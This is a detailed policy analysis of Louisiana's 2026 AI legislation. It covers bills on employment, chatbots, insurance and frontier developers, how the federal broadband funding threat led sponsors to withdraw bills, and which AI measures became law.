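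The larger bill, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 421* (2026), would have restricted how employers use AI as well as making them disclose it. It covered employers of every size, and it defined an automated decision system to include any score or recommendation from AI, statistical modeling or data analytics that helps a manager make a decision. Employers would have had to tell workers about such a system 30 days before first using it, and tell job applicants when they applied. The bill would have banned employers from using facial or emotion recognition, and from predicting a worker's beliefs or health for reasons unrelated to the job.

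The most burdensome requirement was human review. An employer could not have fired or disciplined anyone based only on a system's output. For any employment decision the system assisted, including shift assignments, a trained reviewer would have had to investigate separately and find supporting evidence. The worker could then have appealed within 30 days to someone who had no part in the decision, and the employer would have had 14 business days to reply. This process makes sense for a dismissal, but it would probably have made the software pointless for scheduling shifts.

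Louisiana Works, the state labor agency, would have enforced the bill with a $500 civil penalty, and the bill also allowed lawsuits. The agency asked for 16 new employees and $2.56 million in the first year, according to the Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office's *Fiscal Note on HB 421* (2026), and its yearly estimates total about $11.9 million over five years. The Fiscal Office, which estimates the cost of bills for lawmakers, could not corroborate that the agency needed this much. Louisiana Works would have had to collect more than 5,000 penalties of $500 to cover its first-year request.

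### Chatbots and consumers

Carlson's bill, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 734* (2026), lists nine rights, including the rights to know whether one is talking to a machine and to control one's children's use of AI. The list would have changed nothing by itself, because the same section states that it creates no "new or independent rights", and the binding rules are in other sections.

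The most developed of the bills would have regulated companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. A minor would have needed a parent's consent to hold an account. The parent could then have obtained copies of every conversation, limited the hours of use, and received a notice if the child expressed an intent to self-harm. Every hour, the chatbot would have had to remind the child to take a break and state that it was not human. For knowing or reckless violations, the attorney general could have imposed penalties of up to $50,000 each, and a minor could have recovered up to $10,000.

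Other parts of HB 734 applied much more broadly. Every operator of a bot, including a store's customer service bot, would have had to show an hourly pop-up stating that the user was not talking to a person. The penalty was again up to $50,000 per violation, but here the violation did not have to be knowing. The bill also barred any "artificial intelligence technology company", a term that included any business that "implements" AI, from disclosing users' personal information without first removing identifying details. The only exception was for disclosures required by law. Read literally, the bill would have prevented an online shop that used AI from giving a customer's address to a courier, even with the customer's permission. The sponsors surely did not intend this, and an amendment could have fixed it.

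HB 734 also required consent for the commercial use of anyone's likeness, whether or not AI had produced it, and barred the state from buying AI from companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. The purchasing rule was among the AI provisions least likely to draw federal opposition in 2026, because the March framework leaves a state's own use of AI to the state.

Boyd's "People's A.I. Act", the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 791* (2026), was stricter on companies. It would have applied to anyone who makes a chatbot available, with no exemption for small businesses. Providers could not have sold users' conversations, used them to target advertising, or trained models on minors' conversations. To train on an adult's conversations, they would have needed consent through a separate request that was as easy to refuse as to accept. Police and other government bodies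 would have needed a wiretap warrant to make a provider hand over conversations.

Providers would also have had to assess their chatbots every month for risks of harm and publish information about them, under rules that the attorney general had yet to write. HB 791 would have made a provider liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot, even if the provider had "exercised all reasonable care". Ordinary product liability usually requires a defect, and the bill did not mention one. Users could have sued for at least $5,000 per privacy violation, and the attorney general or a district attorney could have sued on the public's behalf. The Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office's *Fiscal Note on HB 791* (2026) estimates the cost to the state at $256,243 in the first year and $1,306,496 over five years, mostly for one lawyer and one assistant in the attorney general's office.

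Green's HB 295 was stricter than HB 734 about children's use of AI. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would have barred minors from using AI companions, even with a parent's consent, and required chatbot companies to verify ages by something better than a typed-in birth date. It would also have prohibited chatbots that solicit minors into sexually explicit conduct or encourage them to commit suicide. Violators could have been jailed for up to a year, and the criminal fine and the civil penalty for each violation could both have reached $100,000.

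Several shorter bills dealt with deception. Landry's HB 425 would have prohibited misleading communications with consumers through automated systems, and violators would have faced damages, injunctions and civil penalties, according to BillTrack50's summary (2026). Bayham's HB 230 required a clear label on AI-generated images, video and audio and treated a missing label as an unfair trade practice, according to the Louisiana House Legislative Services' *Digest HB 230 Original* (2026). Bayham's HB 686 proposed a misdemeanor for unlawful uses of AI in telephone calls. Domangue's HB 197, on health care providers' use of AI, was the only one of the eleven sent to the health committee.

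### Insurance

Jordan's bill, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 880* (2026), would have applied to insurers that use algorithms to set prices, accept customers or handle claims in home, car, health, life and commercial insurance. An independent actuary or data scientist would have had to test each system every year for "disparate impact", meaning a statistically significant difference in outcomes between a protected group and similar customers outside it. If a variable such as a ZIP code contributed to the difference, the insurer would have had to show that sound actuarial principles justified the variable and that no alternative would serve the same purpose with less discrimination. The bill would also have banned home insurers from using credit scores.

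A licensed claims professional would have had to approve every claims payment decision, and customers could have demanded an explanation and human review of any adverse decision. Fines would have ranged from $5,000 for a missing disclosure to $250,000 for using a banned variable. Customers could also have sued for up to $10,000 per violation without proving a financial loss.

The Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office estimated in its *Fiscal Note on HB 880* (2026) that the Insurance Department would have needed $1,029,533 in the first year and about $4.4 million over five years to carry out the bill. Most of this would have gone to outside consultants, at $650,000 a year, because the department planned to hire only one new examiner.

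HB 880 got a hearing on April 23, when Jordan presented it to the House Insurance Committee. The committee adopted technical amendments 10–0. Jordan then moved to defer the bill, and the committee agreed 12–0, about 15 minutes after finishing the previous bill. The Louisiana House Committee on Insurance's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) lists four witness cards in opposition and one in support. Stronger proposed changes, in the committee's *House Committee Amendments* (2026), would have prohibited any algorithmic decision that results in disparate impact. The committee's *Roll Call and Record Vote* (2026) shows no vote on them.

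At the hearing, Jordan handed out a resolution defending state regulation of AI in insurance under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal law that leaves insurance mostly to the states. This is a good argument against preemption, but it does not really address the broadband threat, because a state can lose a grant over a law it has every right to pass.

### Developers of advanced models

Miller's SB 474 was the only one of the eleven bills aimed specifically at the companies that build the most powerful AI models. It would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to BillTrack50's *LA SB474* (2026). The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 474* (2026) covers transparency about models, management of catastrophic risks, reports of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers, with penalties for violations. The risks it addressed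 included AI contributing to cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, according to LegiPlex's summary (2026). The bill would also have overridden local AI rules, much as Trump wanted Congress to override state ones.

A Senate committee approved SB 474 without objection on April 15, on a motion by Edward Price, a Democrat (Louisiana Legislature, *SB474*, 2026). Six days later, the full Senate amended the bill and returned it to the calendar. Miller had filed it eleven days after the release of the March framework, which included a request that states not regulate AI development, so Miller either did not think the framework covered the bill or was willing to take the risk.

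### Broad rules and specific harms

The Pelican Institute objected to these bills for reasons unrelated to the broadband money. Its senior vice president, Erin Bendily, distinguished "broad regulation of AI technology" from "targeted solutions to specific harms", and gave deepfake pornography, election interference and fraudulent robocalls as examples of harms worth targeting. The institute classed HB 734 and HB 791 as broad regulation. It agreed that the harms they addressed were real, but argued that existing consumer protection law was a more reliable remedy. It also warned that HB 791's monthly assessments would make AI too expensive for small businesses.

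The institute is right about small businesses, because HB 791 exempted nobody. It feared that the bill would chill innovation until AI "stops improving for its users", but one state's law seems unlikely to do that. The institute also overstated the reach of HB 734, which it thought would apply to all AI technology. Most of that bill is about chatbots and likenesses, though its rule on personal data comes close to covering everyone.

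The sponsors' best reply, in the findings of HB 880, is that models trained on historical data inherit the effects of past discrimination in housing and lending, and that customers need transparency to challenge decisions about their coverage. Louisiana already prohibits unfair discrimination in insurance, but a homeowner who does not know that an algorithm set the premium, or which data it used, has little chance of invoking that prohibition. The reasoning behind HB 421 is much the same. The Pelican Institute's argument from existing law is stronger against HB 157, because the victim can usually see the offending advertisement and already has a right to sue.

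Bendily's distinction matches the session's results fairly well. Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026) reports that the laws that took effect on August 1 include rules on AI in campaign robocalls and political advertisements and wider penalties for AI-generated sexual imagery. But HB 157 and HB 686 were also narrow, and both stalled.

### Which bills the December order could have reached

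HB 880 was the bill most exposed to the order. Like the Colorado law that the order attacks, it would have held companies responsible for unequal results, even unintended ones. It would also have barred insurers from using credit scores "notwithstanding any actuarial justification", though the scores may help predict which homeowners will file claims. The administration could have argued that this would force a model to give less truthful answers. Jordan could have replied that the bill limited what insurers may consider without requiring any model to state a falsehood, and that states restricted insurers' rating factors long before AI. Jordan's reading fits the order's wording better, but the commerce secretary would have made the decision, and the bill clearly resembled Colorado's law.

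HB 791's First Amendment risk came from its disclosure requirements. Courts usually let states require businesses to make short, factual disclosures, such as a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot. The monthly publications were more vulnerable because the attorney general could have required companies to publish judgments about how dangerous their own products were. A company has a much stronger First Amendment objection to publishing such judgments than to stating a fact.

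State officials also warned lawmakers about both bills, but less accurately about HB 791. In its April 9 note on HB 880, the Fiscal Office correctly reported that the order threatened non-deployment funds and that the commerce secretary would identify the onerous laws. Three days later, in its note on HB 791, the office wrongly said that the Justice Department's litigation task force would identify them, and it described the threat as applying to BEAD funding in general. It also passed on a warning from the state's administration department that losing the money would substantially affect the work of bringing broadband to the state. Anyone who read only the second note would have thought that the construction money was at risk.

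HB 157, by contrast, fell under none of the grounds the order names. It required no disclosures, did not address the accuracy of a model's output, and applied only when someone used another person's identity commercially without consent. The commerce secretary could still have listed it, but would have needed a different reason.

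## How lawmakers came to withdraw bills in March 2026

Senator Jay Luneau's Senate Bill (SB) 246, on AI in health insurance decisions, is the best documented of the bills that sponsors dropped in March. A committee had approved it without objection, and it was awaiting a full Senate vote when Luneau, a Democrat from Alexandria, dropped it, saying he wanted to protect the state's broadband money. By then the state's main business lobby had objected to the bill, and the White House and Governor Landry's office were in contact with legislators about AI.

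### What SB 246 would have required

SB 246 dealt with utilization review, in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary and whether to pay for it. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 246* (2026) covers insurers, pharmacy benefit managers (companies that run drug coverage) and outside review firms that use AI for this work. It also covers any "automated decision system", a term broad enough to include an ordinary statistical model whose score helps a person decide.

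The bill would have let insurers use software for advice, but human reviewers would have had to use independent judgment to decide whether to refuse a claim as medically unnecessary or refuse a procedure that needs prior authorization. A licensed physician would have had to read the patient's record personally and sign any refusal. The software could not have based its recommendation solely on data about groups of patients.

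Insurers would have had to tell both the patient and the state's Insurance Department whenever AI played any part in a coverage decision. The patient could then have appealed and obtained copies of the relevant documents about the system, and the insurer would have been barred from using AI again to review that claim. If AI had "materially contributed" to a refusal, the refusal would have been invalid unless the insurer proved that it had reached the decision by documented clinical judgment, "without reliance upon algorithmic output".

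The bill would have let the insurance commissioner audit any system, demand its data sources and training parameters, and order an independent review at the insurer's expense. It set no fines of its own and created no new right to sue, so it was milder in that respect than HB 880, the other insurance bill. It would have applied to new policies from January 1, 2027, and to all older ones by January 1, 2028.

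The text still needed work. One clause banned any system that "delays, denies, or modifies healthcare services", with no exception for refusals that a doctor had approved. Read literally, it would have barred insurers from using AI in refusals at all, making the detailed rules for that use pointless. The presumption of invalidity was also harsher than it looks, because almost any score counted as an automated decision system. An insurer would have had to prove that a doctor who had seen the score did not rely on it.

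Neither of the December order's two grounds fitted SB 246 well, though the bill came a little closer than its subject suggests because it would have made insurers disclose their use of AI. A notice telling a patient that software helped decide a claim is short and factual, so it is hard to call unconstitutional, and insurance regulators routinely inspect insurers' methods. The bill also did not require any model to change a truthful output.

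### From the committee to the calendar

The Senate Insurance Committee heard the bill on March 11, the third day of the session. About 17 minutes passed between the first motion and the last, according to the times in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Committee on Insurance* (2026). Without objection, the committee adopted four sets of amendments and then approved the bill on a motion by its co-author, Senator Regina Barrow.

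The committee's amendments made Luneau's bill much tougher. They added a requirement for a physician's signature, a presumption against AI-assisted refusals and audit powers for the commissioner. Senator Bass, who offered them, said the signature would prevent an algorithm's "rubber stamp", according to Citizen Portal's *Senate panel advances bill requiring human review and disclosure when AI influences* (2026), a machine-written summary of the hearing. Luneau said he wanted a broad definition of automated systems to avoid loopholes. Barrow asked how and when patients would learn that an insurer had used AI, and senators expected the Insurance Department to settle that by rule. The chair said there was no opposition, according to the same summary.

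The December order was three months old by then, and March 11 was also the Commerce Department's deadline for naming state laws it considered onerous. The order alone evidently had not made a committee in a Republican Senate cautious about AI.

On March 16 the Senate adopted the committee's amendments to SB 246, and the official history says the bill was "passed to third reading and final passage". This put the bill in line for a vote but did not pass it. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB246* (2026) lists no floor vote at any point in the session.

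The opposition appeared at this stage. The Louisiana Association of Business and Industry, the state's main business lobby, sent a memo warning that the bill could create "unnecessary compliance burdens for businesses operating across the state". The Center Square reported that the association made three further points:

- AI systems are "inherently interstate and global", so a federal framework suits them better than state oversight.
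- SB 246 would put Louisiana at a competitive disadvantage and duplicate work that belongs to Congress.
- Under the December order, states with onerous AI laws could lose some of their remaining BEAD funds.

The complaint about compliance costs had some merit, given the quarterly reviews and the burden of proof in appeals. The argument about Congress was weaker, because states have regulated insurance for generations with Congress's approval, and Congress had passed no law on AI in coverage decisions that SB 246 would duplicate.

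Luneau promised the association that he would amend the bill. The floor debate was scheduled for a Monday, then moved to Tuesday and then to Wednesday. The Monday was almost certainly March 23, because the bill became ready for a vote only on March 16 and The Center Square wrote its report before another AI bill left the House on March 30. The only entry for March 23 in the official history is that the Senate returned SB 246 to the calendar, subject to call.

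The official file does not contain the amendment Luneau promised. Its only floor amendment, the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Floor Amendments* (2026), deletes the word "an" in five places to correct the grammar. By the end of the month Luneau had decided to stop pursuing the bill. He told NOLA.com that he had learned it put BEAD money at risk, and that "we stand to lose a lot of money", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). The bill stayed on the calendar until May 28, four days before the session ended, when the Senate called it up and withdrew it from its files.

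### Calls from the White House and the governor's office

Luneau filed SB 246 on February 26, and Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican from Gretna, filed his two bills on February 13 and 25, all more than two months after Trump signed the order. The Louisiana Illuminator reported that it was unclear why the threat had not stopped legislators from drafting AI bills. Cox said they "started to hear the grumblings after the bills were filed".

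Some of the complaints were public. Josh Fleig, chief innovation officer at the state agency Louisiana Economic Development, told The Center Square (2026) that the federal government had warned states "not to pass a bunch of restrictive AI laws" and could withhold money from those that did. On March 17, Red River Radio's *La. Lawmakers Face High Stakes Risks vs. Rewards with Nearly 20 A.I* (2026) reported that roughly $800 million could be at risk. Anyone following the session closely would have known of the risk about a week before SB 246 went back to the calendar.

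The private contacts are harder to date. Senate President Cameron Henry told the Illuminator on March 30 that he had spoken with the White House twice by phone about AI legislation. He did not seem to have received clear instructions. "We're trying to figure out what we're doing," he said of the AI bills.

Henry gave the White House a list of House and Senate bills so that officials could identify the ones that concerned them, the radio station ALT 92.3 later reported. He also agreed to pause state action at the administration's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Pressures GOP-led States to Back Off AI Regulations* (2026), which summarizes a late-April Wall Street Journal report. Henry warned Congress, "We can't sit around and wait forever." A White House official described the administration's contacts with states as routine coordination. Pluribus News' *White House ramps up pressure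 on states eyeing AI regulations* also reports that the White House had engaged with Louisiana lawmakers.

Henry had a practical reason to hand over the list, because Commerce had not published its own list of onerous laws and asking was the quickest way to find out which bills federal officials disliked. But the order contains no procedure for clearing bills in advance. So Henry was in effect letting federal officials comment on state legislation before his members had voted on it, with no assurance that Commerce would follow the officials' advice. It is also unclear what he agreed to pause. Bills on AI-generated child sexual abuse material kept moving, and in mid-April a Senate committee approved SB 474, which would regulate the largest AI developers.

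A few legislators who had dropped bills told the Illuminator that Governor Landry's office had asked them to. Cox, one of them, said the request covered both of his bills, one on the commercial use of people's identities and the other on automated employment decisions. Landry's communications director, Kate Kelly, declined to say whether the governor had asked anyone to pull a bill over the broadband threat.

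NOLA.com reported, according to Broadband Breakfast, that Landry told Cox that Trump administration officials opposed the two bills. This differs slightly from the account in which the governor made a request of his own. Both could be true, since Landry's office may have told Cox of the objection and asked him to act on it. If federal officials did object to Cox's identity bill, they went well beyond the grounds named in the order.

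### Which bills the count of seven includes

The Illuminator interviewed legislators in the last days of March and sorted them by what they planned to do. Six said they were shelving seven bills between them, two were unsure whether to go on, and five were still pursuing at least six bills. The article describes five of the seven shelved bills by subject but gives no bill numbers for them. Some are easy to identify and others are not:

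| Subject of the shelved bill | Bill | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| AI in health insurance coverage decisions | SB 246 (Luneau) | Confirmed by the sponsor |
| AI copies of a person's identity or artistic material | HB 157 (Cox) | Sponsor's statement and the bill's text |
| Disclosure of AI in employment decisions | HB 421 (Cox) | Sponsor's statement and the bill's text |
| AI in medical treatment | Probably HB 197 (Domangue) | Inference from the bill's title |
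| Chatbots' interactions with children | HB 295 (Green) or HB 734 (Carlson) | Inference from the bills' contents |
| Two bills with no description | Unknown | None |

The Louisiana Legislature's *HB 157 Draft* (2026) summarizes the bill as a right to sue for misuse of a person's identity by AI, which fits Cox's account, so the match for HB 157 is secure. Since Cox accounts for two of the seven bills, the other five legislators must have shelved one each. Luneau was one of them, which leaves four sponsors and four bills without a confirmed name.

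Representative Josh Carlson's HB 734, the "A.I. Bill of Rights", is very likely one of those four. The House officially withdrew it from its files on March 30, when the Illuminator was conducting interviews. The Pelican Institute's *Breaking the Cycle of Bad Regulation* (2026) places the withdrawal in early April.

DeSmog's *In Louisiana, Data Center Hype Faces AI Regulation and Community Resistance* (2026), a republished Illuminator analysis from later in the session, counts at least 24 bills restricting AI. Nine were moving, 12 were waiting for consideration and four had been deferred or withdrawn. (These add up to 25, so one bill may appear twice.) Sponsors had not necessarily changed their minds between the earlier count of seven and this count of four, because the later tally appears to go by formal status, which does not distinguish a bill whose sponsor has quietly given up from one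 still awaiting consideration. Cox's two bills were still pending in committee, and SB 246 was still on the Senate calendar.

### Whether rural broadband was at risk

Cox told the Illuminator that he liked his bill, but "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money. I'm not going to jeopardize that." He was partly mistaken about what the money was for. The order did not affect the construction funds for connecting homes and businesses, many of them in the rural parishes he wanted to protect.

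Those parishes could still have lost the remaining money, which might have paid for telehealth or for teaching people to use their new connections. Luneau's description of it as money "that would help a lot of people" is fair. But a rural household waiting for a fiber line would have received it with or without SB 246.

Legislators could have learned this at the time, since Fleig told The Center Square that the threat was to "non-deployment funding". But the same article wrongly described the $800 million as Louisiana's entire allocation, so a reader could conclude that the whole grant was in danger. Red River Radio gave the same figure next to a description of how BEAD brings internet service to rural communities, without distinguishing between deployment and non-deployment funding.

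There were also signs that Louisiana would not be the administration's first target. On March 6, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) predicted that the administration would start with Colorado's AI law and with California's and New York's laws on the safety of the most advanced models. Broadband Breakfast reported that NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, had said in February that the agency was trying to narrow the definition of an onerous law.

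Lawmakers had reason to be cautious because NTIA had been unpredictable. It had already rewritten BEAD's rules once and withdrawn approvals that states were relying on. In June 2025, California Assemblywoman Tasha Boerner withdrew a bill that would have required internet companies to offer a $15 plan, after learning that it could endanger the state's $1.86 billion in BEAD money. Her bill concerned the price of broadband, so it was much more closely connected to the grant than an insurance bill is. Still, the episode showed that NTIA was willing to use BEAD money against state legislation and that a sponsor might back down before anyone tested the agency's powers in court.

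The amount of money at stake was also a reason for caution. If passing SB 246 had added even a 1 percent chance of losing the $857 million left after construction, the expected loss would have been about $8.6 million, and a sponsor would have had to believe the bill was worth more than that. But SB 246, an insurance bill, might have added very little risk, because Louisiana already had AI laws that Commerce could have objected to, its leaders were passing more, and NTIA had not promised to release the money to anyone.

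Luneau could also put off a final decision past March, because SB 246 could stay on the calendar until June 1. If the Commerce Department had published a short list of onerous laws in April or May, he could have called the bill up again. Leaving it on the calendar had no disadvantage for him, though he has not said that he was waiting for the list.

Peter Robins-Brown of Louisiana Progress, who had spoken for SB 246 at its hearing, told the Illuminator that it was frustrating to see the state unwilling to approve more AI regulation when there was "clearly bipartisan interest" in dealing with voters' concerns. Cox and Luneau, who had written some of the bills, would have agreed that the interest existed, but they said Louisiana could not afford to act on it that year.

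That answer is reasonable for one sponsor with one bill. It is less convincing for a legislature, because the administration had published neither the list nor the rules it needed to carry out the threat. If states drop bills before then, the administration gets most of what it wants without defending the condition in court, where, as McGrail argues, it might well lose. Louisiana could not have fixed this alone, though, and would have borne all the financial risk of trying.

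### Why the sponsors stopped

The funding threat is the explanation with the best direct evidence. Two sponsors from opposite parties, with three bills between them, gave the broadband money as their reason. Luneau had no obvious motive to invent that reason, since a Democrat gains little by yielding to Trump in public. But the threat alone does not explain the timing, because it was just as real in February, when both men filed their bills. The change came in March, when people with influence over legislators began telling them that their own bills could cost the state money.

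In Cox's case, the influence of the money cannot be separated from that of the governor's wishes. Landry had already vetoed two AI bills in 2024, and a legislator who ignores a governor's request risks a veto and perhaps the loss of help on other bills. Landry's office might have wanted fewer AI laws anyway and used the broadband money as a convenient argument. But a governor with $857 million at stake would have had good reason to make the same calls even if he liked the bills. Luneau's published remarks do not mention a request from Landry.

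Business opposition to SB 246 came first and slowed the bill down. It also went beyond one memo. While still trying to get HB 734 onto the House Commerce Committee's agenda, Carlson complained to The Center Square about business groups, saying, "Anything that effects business they say is bad for business." Business objections did not always prevail. Citizens for a New Louisiana attacked HB 190, which The Center Square also counted as AI regulation, as a burden on small businesses. Representative Laurie Schlegel had already won a 98–0 House vote on the bill and did not amend it in response.

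Luneau's behavior suggests that the broadband money mattered more to him than the business lobby did. When the association complained, he offered to amend the bill, as a sponsor does when he still wants to pass it. He gave up only after hearing about the broadband funds. The two pressures overlapped, though, because the association's memo also raised the funding threat. Lobbyists who had always disliked state regulation now had a much better argument than compliance costs, because they could tell a senator that his bill might cost Louisiana hundreds of millions of dollars.

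Doubts about the bills themselves probably played a smaller part. Henry said he had heard worries about unintended consequences, particularly in fields such as health care that already use AI, and SB 246's loose drafting would have made it easy to criticize. Representative Mike Echols, a Republican from Monroe, preferred a federal framework to conflicting state rules. But sponsors can usually fix drafting by amendment, and neither Cox nor Luneau said he now thought his bill was a bad idea.

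The Pelican Institute gives another reason, saying that the shelved bills' sponsors cited the March framework as a strong incentive to pause. It doesn't name the sponsors and had campaigned against the bills, so its account deserves some caution. The dates fit, since the White House published the framework three days before SB 246 went back to the calendar. But if legislators read the framework as a guide to which bills would put the broadband money at risk, the funding threat may still have been their reason for pausing.

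Some sponsors may have had less choice than the word "withdrawn" suggests. Carlson had trouble getting onto the Commerce Committee's agenda before his bill was withdrawn, and the four other AI bills that the House sent to that committee on March 9 never left it. Representative Mike Bayham, a Republican from Chalmette, told the Illuminator that he would press on with at least two bills if allowed. None of the legislators who spoke to reporters accused House leaders of blocking AI bills because of the broadband money. But a sponsor who could not get a hearing, and who was then told that his bill endangered $800 million, had little to lose by withdrawing it.

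## The AI bills that lawmakers kept pursuing from April to June 2026

Representative Mike Bayham, who had told reporters in March that he would keep going if allowed, had filed three AI bills. The one on campaign calls became law, and the other two never left committee. Overall, lawmakers passed bills that target AI-made sexual images and require campaigns and doctors to disclose their use of AI. Nearly every bill aimed at AI companies, insurers or employers failed.

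The Louisiana House of Representatives' *Session Wrap* (2026), dated June 25, lists six AI measures that completed the legislative process. A data privacy law that affects AI without mentioning it brings the total to seven.

| Bill | Sponsor | Subject | Outcome | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 119 | Bryan Fontenot (R) | Sexual deepfakes | Act 782 | August 1, 2026 |
| SB 42 | Rick Edmonds (R) | Using AI to create child sexual abuse material | Completed the process | August 1, 2026 |
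| SB 110 | Heather Cloud (R) | Training AI on children's images to produce such material | Act 211 | August 1, 2026 |
| HB 639 | Mike Bayham (R) | AI voices in campaign calls | Act 559, signed May 29 | August 1, 2026 |
| HB 459 | Mandie Landry (D) | AI likenesses of candidates | Act 806, signed June 9 | August 1, 2026 |
| HB 475 | Stephanie Berault (R) | AI transcription of medical visits | Act 649, signed June 2 | August 1, 2026 |
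| SB 386 | Patrick Connick (R) | Data privacy | Act 502, signed May 29 | January 1, 2027 |

Records show that Governor Jeff Landry signed the four bills with a date in the table. HB 119 and SB 110 have act numbers, so they became law, but he may not have signed them, because a Louisiana bill also becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it in time. SB 42 very probably became law too. The House list, published more than three weeks after the session ended, includes it with no sign of a veto. However, the list gives no act number for it, and Phelps Dunbar omits it from an August summary of the new laws.

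### Sexual images made with AI

HB 119 followed a case in Lafourche Parish in which a middle school student allegedly used AI to make fake nude images of classmates and spread them. Under the resulting law, the Ivy Daniels Act, anyone who knowingly creates or possesses AI-generated material showing a minor engaged in sexual conduct faces five to 20 years at hard labor, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. According to Phelps Dunbar, at least five years of any such prison sentence must be served without parole, probation or suspension. The act also makes it a felony to possess or distribute AI-generated sexually explicit images of other people, including adults, without their consent. An educator who victimizes a student can get two additional years.

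The act has separate rules for offenders under 17. According to Phelps Dunbar, they may not possess AI images of another person nude or undressed if they intend to coerce, harass or intimidate someone. The House's less detailed summary makes the ban sound as if it covers any AI image of another person. Within the first five days of each school year, principals must tell parents and students from sixth grade up about the offenses.

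SB 42 prohibits using AI to create child sexual abuse material. SB 110 covers using a child's image to train a model for that purpose, and it extends the legal definition of such material to digitally generated representations of children under 17. In its March framework, the administration asked states not to regulate AI development, which SB 110 does if taken literally. But nobody in the administration was likely to defend training a model to produce child abuse images, and the framework's example of a state law worth keeping was a ban on them. The sponsors therefore had little to fear, even though the broadband condition contained no exception for child safety.

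Two milder deepfake bills by Senator Regina Barrow, a Democrat, failed. SB 346 would have prohibited using deepfakes against schoolchildren, and SB 347 would have added unlawful deepfakes to the "power-based violence" covered by the state's campus safety law. LegiList showed both in committee in early May, and neither appears on the House's list of completed AI measures. HB 119 overlapped with much of SB 346, so Barrow's colleagues may have seen no need for a second law.

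### AI voices in campaign calls

Bayham's HB 639 requires a "clear and understandable disclosure" at the start of any campaign call that uses AI to produce a public figure's voice. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 559* (2026) defines public figures broadly, including elected officials, famous people, paid speakers, and anyone who is "not a household name" but has ended up at the forefront of a public controversy.

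The Board of Ethics enforces the act, with civil fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The board does not have to prove that the caller meant to deceive anyone. The act also has no exception for consent, so a candidate who clones his own voice to make thousands of calls must still disclose that. The new rule does not cover an invented AI voice or an imitation of a private citizen. Telephone companies, internet providers, online platforms and broadcasters are not liable for what other people send through them.

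The bill met little resistance. The House passed it 85–11 on April 14, and the Senate passed it 33–0 on May 12. The House accepted the Senate's changes 90–0 on May 20 (Louisiana Legislature, *HB639*, 2026).

### AI likenesses of candidates

HB 459 was harder to pass. Its sponsor, Representative Mandie Landry of New Orleans, won a 12–0 committee vote on April 1, but on April 9 the House amended the bill and returned it to the calendar. LegiList wrongly marked it as failed, as it had with SB 474. On May 5 the House called the bill up, amended it again and passed it 67–34, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB459* (2026).

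The House amendments weakened the bill. They kept the maximum fine at the existing $2,000 instead of raising it to $10,000, and they replaced a prescribed form of disclosure with a requirement that the disclosure be clear and understandable, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Green Sheet Redigest* (2026). A Senate committee then rewrote the definition of a political advertisement and the standard for criminal penalties, and the Senate passed the bill 35–2 on May 26. The House rejected the Senate's version 95–0, which sent the bill to a conference committee of three members from each chamber. On June 1, the last day of the session, the House adopted the committee's compromise 83–9 and the Senate adopted it 37–0. House votes against the bill had fallen from 34 to nine, though nine fewer members voted.

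The final text, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 806* (2026), requires a disclosure only if an advertisement meets all of these conditions:

- It expressly supports or opposes someone or something on the ballot, or can only reasonably be understood as an appeal for votes.
- It portrays a candidate or an elected official subject to recall.
- AI has created or altered it so that a reasonable observer would take it for a real record of what that person said or did.
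- It "would falsely appear to replace an individual's likeness" with that of the candidate or official.

An earlier version required disclosure for any AI-created portrayal of a candidate, but only in the 60 days before an election. The final version applies year-round but covers fewer portrayals. For example, it does not require a label on an obvious cartoon.

The last condition could cause trouble in court. A video that puts a candidate's face on somebody else's body meets it, but a video generated from scratch less clearly does, because it replaces nobody. Representative Landry's example to the Louisiana Radio Network was an AI video of a candidate robbing a bank. The act may cover that video only if its maker started with footage of a real robber. The legislature surely meant to cover both kinds of video, and a judge might read the text that way, but courts usually interpret criminal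 laws narrowly.

Violators face a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Prosecutors must prove an intent to injure the person's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. Media companies are exempt if they broadcast a paid advertisement but have no control over its content.

The radio network cited the Republican runoff for the U.S. Senate between Julia Letlow and John Fleming, both targets of AI attack ads, as evidence that the law was needed. But Act 806 uses a definition of a candidate from another state law that excludes people running for president or Congress, so it apparently would not have protected either Senate candidate. Representative Landry said that legislators had passed the bill before many of those ads appeared, when "a lot of people were hesitant" about going further, and that some would want a stronger law in 2027.

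Governor Landry signed HB 459, which became Act 806, less than two years after he vetoed, on First Amendment grounds, a ban on deceptive election deepfakes. Act 806 lets campaigns publish any fake if they label it, but this can't fully explain why he signed it, because in 2024 he also vetoed a bill that only required disclosure. He may have accepted Act 806 because it also requires proof of intent and covers only fakes that look authentic.

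### AI transcription at the doctor's office

Representative Stephanie Berault's HB 475 concerns software that records a medical visit and drafts the doctor's notes. As filed, the bill would have required the patient's verbal consent and given patients who refused the right to an appointment without AI transcription (Louisiana Legislature).

The House removed patients' right to refuse recording. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026), the version that emerged from the House's early work on the bill, required a health care professional only to tell the patient before recording, and it contained no penalty. The Senate then let licensing boards discipline professionals who violated the requirement, but protected those professionals from lawsuits unless they had acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct, as the Louisiana Legislature's *House Summary of Senate Amendments*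 (2026) explains.

The weaker bill passed without a dissenting vote. Recording Law's *Louisiana HB 475* (2026) lists votes of 97–0 in the House, 35–0 in the Senate and 99–0 in the House on the final version. The governor signed it on June 2, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB475* (2026), where the bill's title still describes it as requiring consent.

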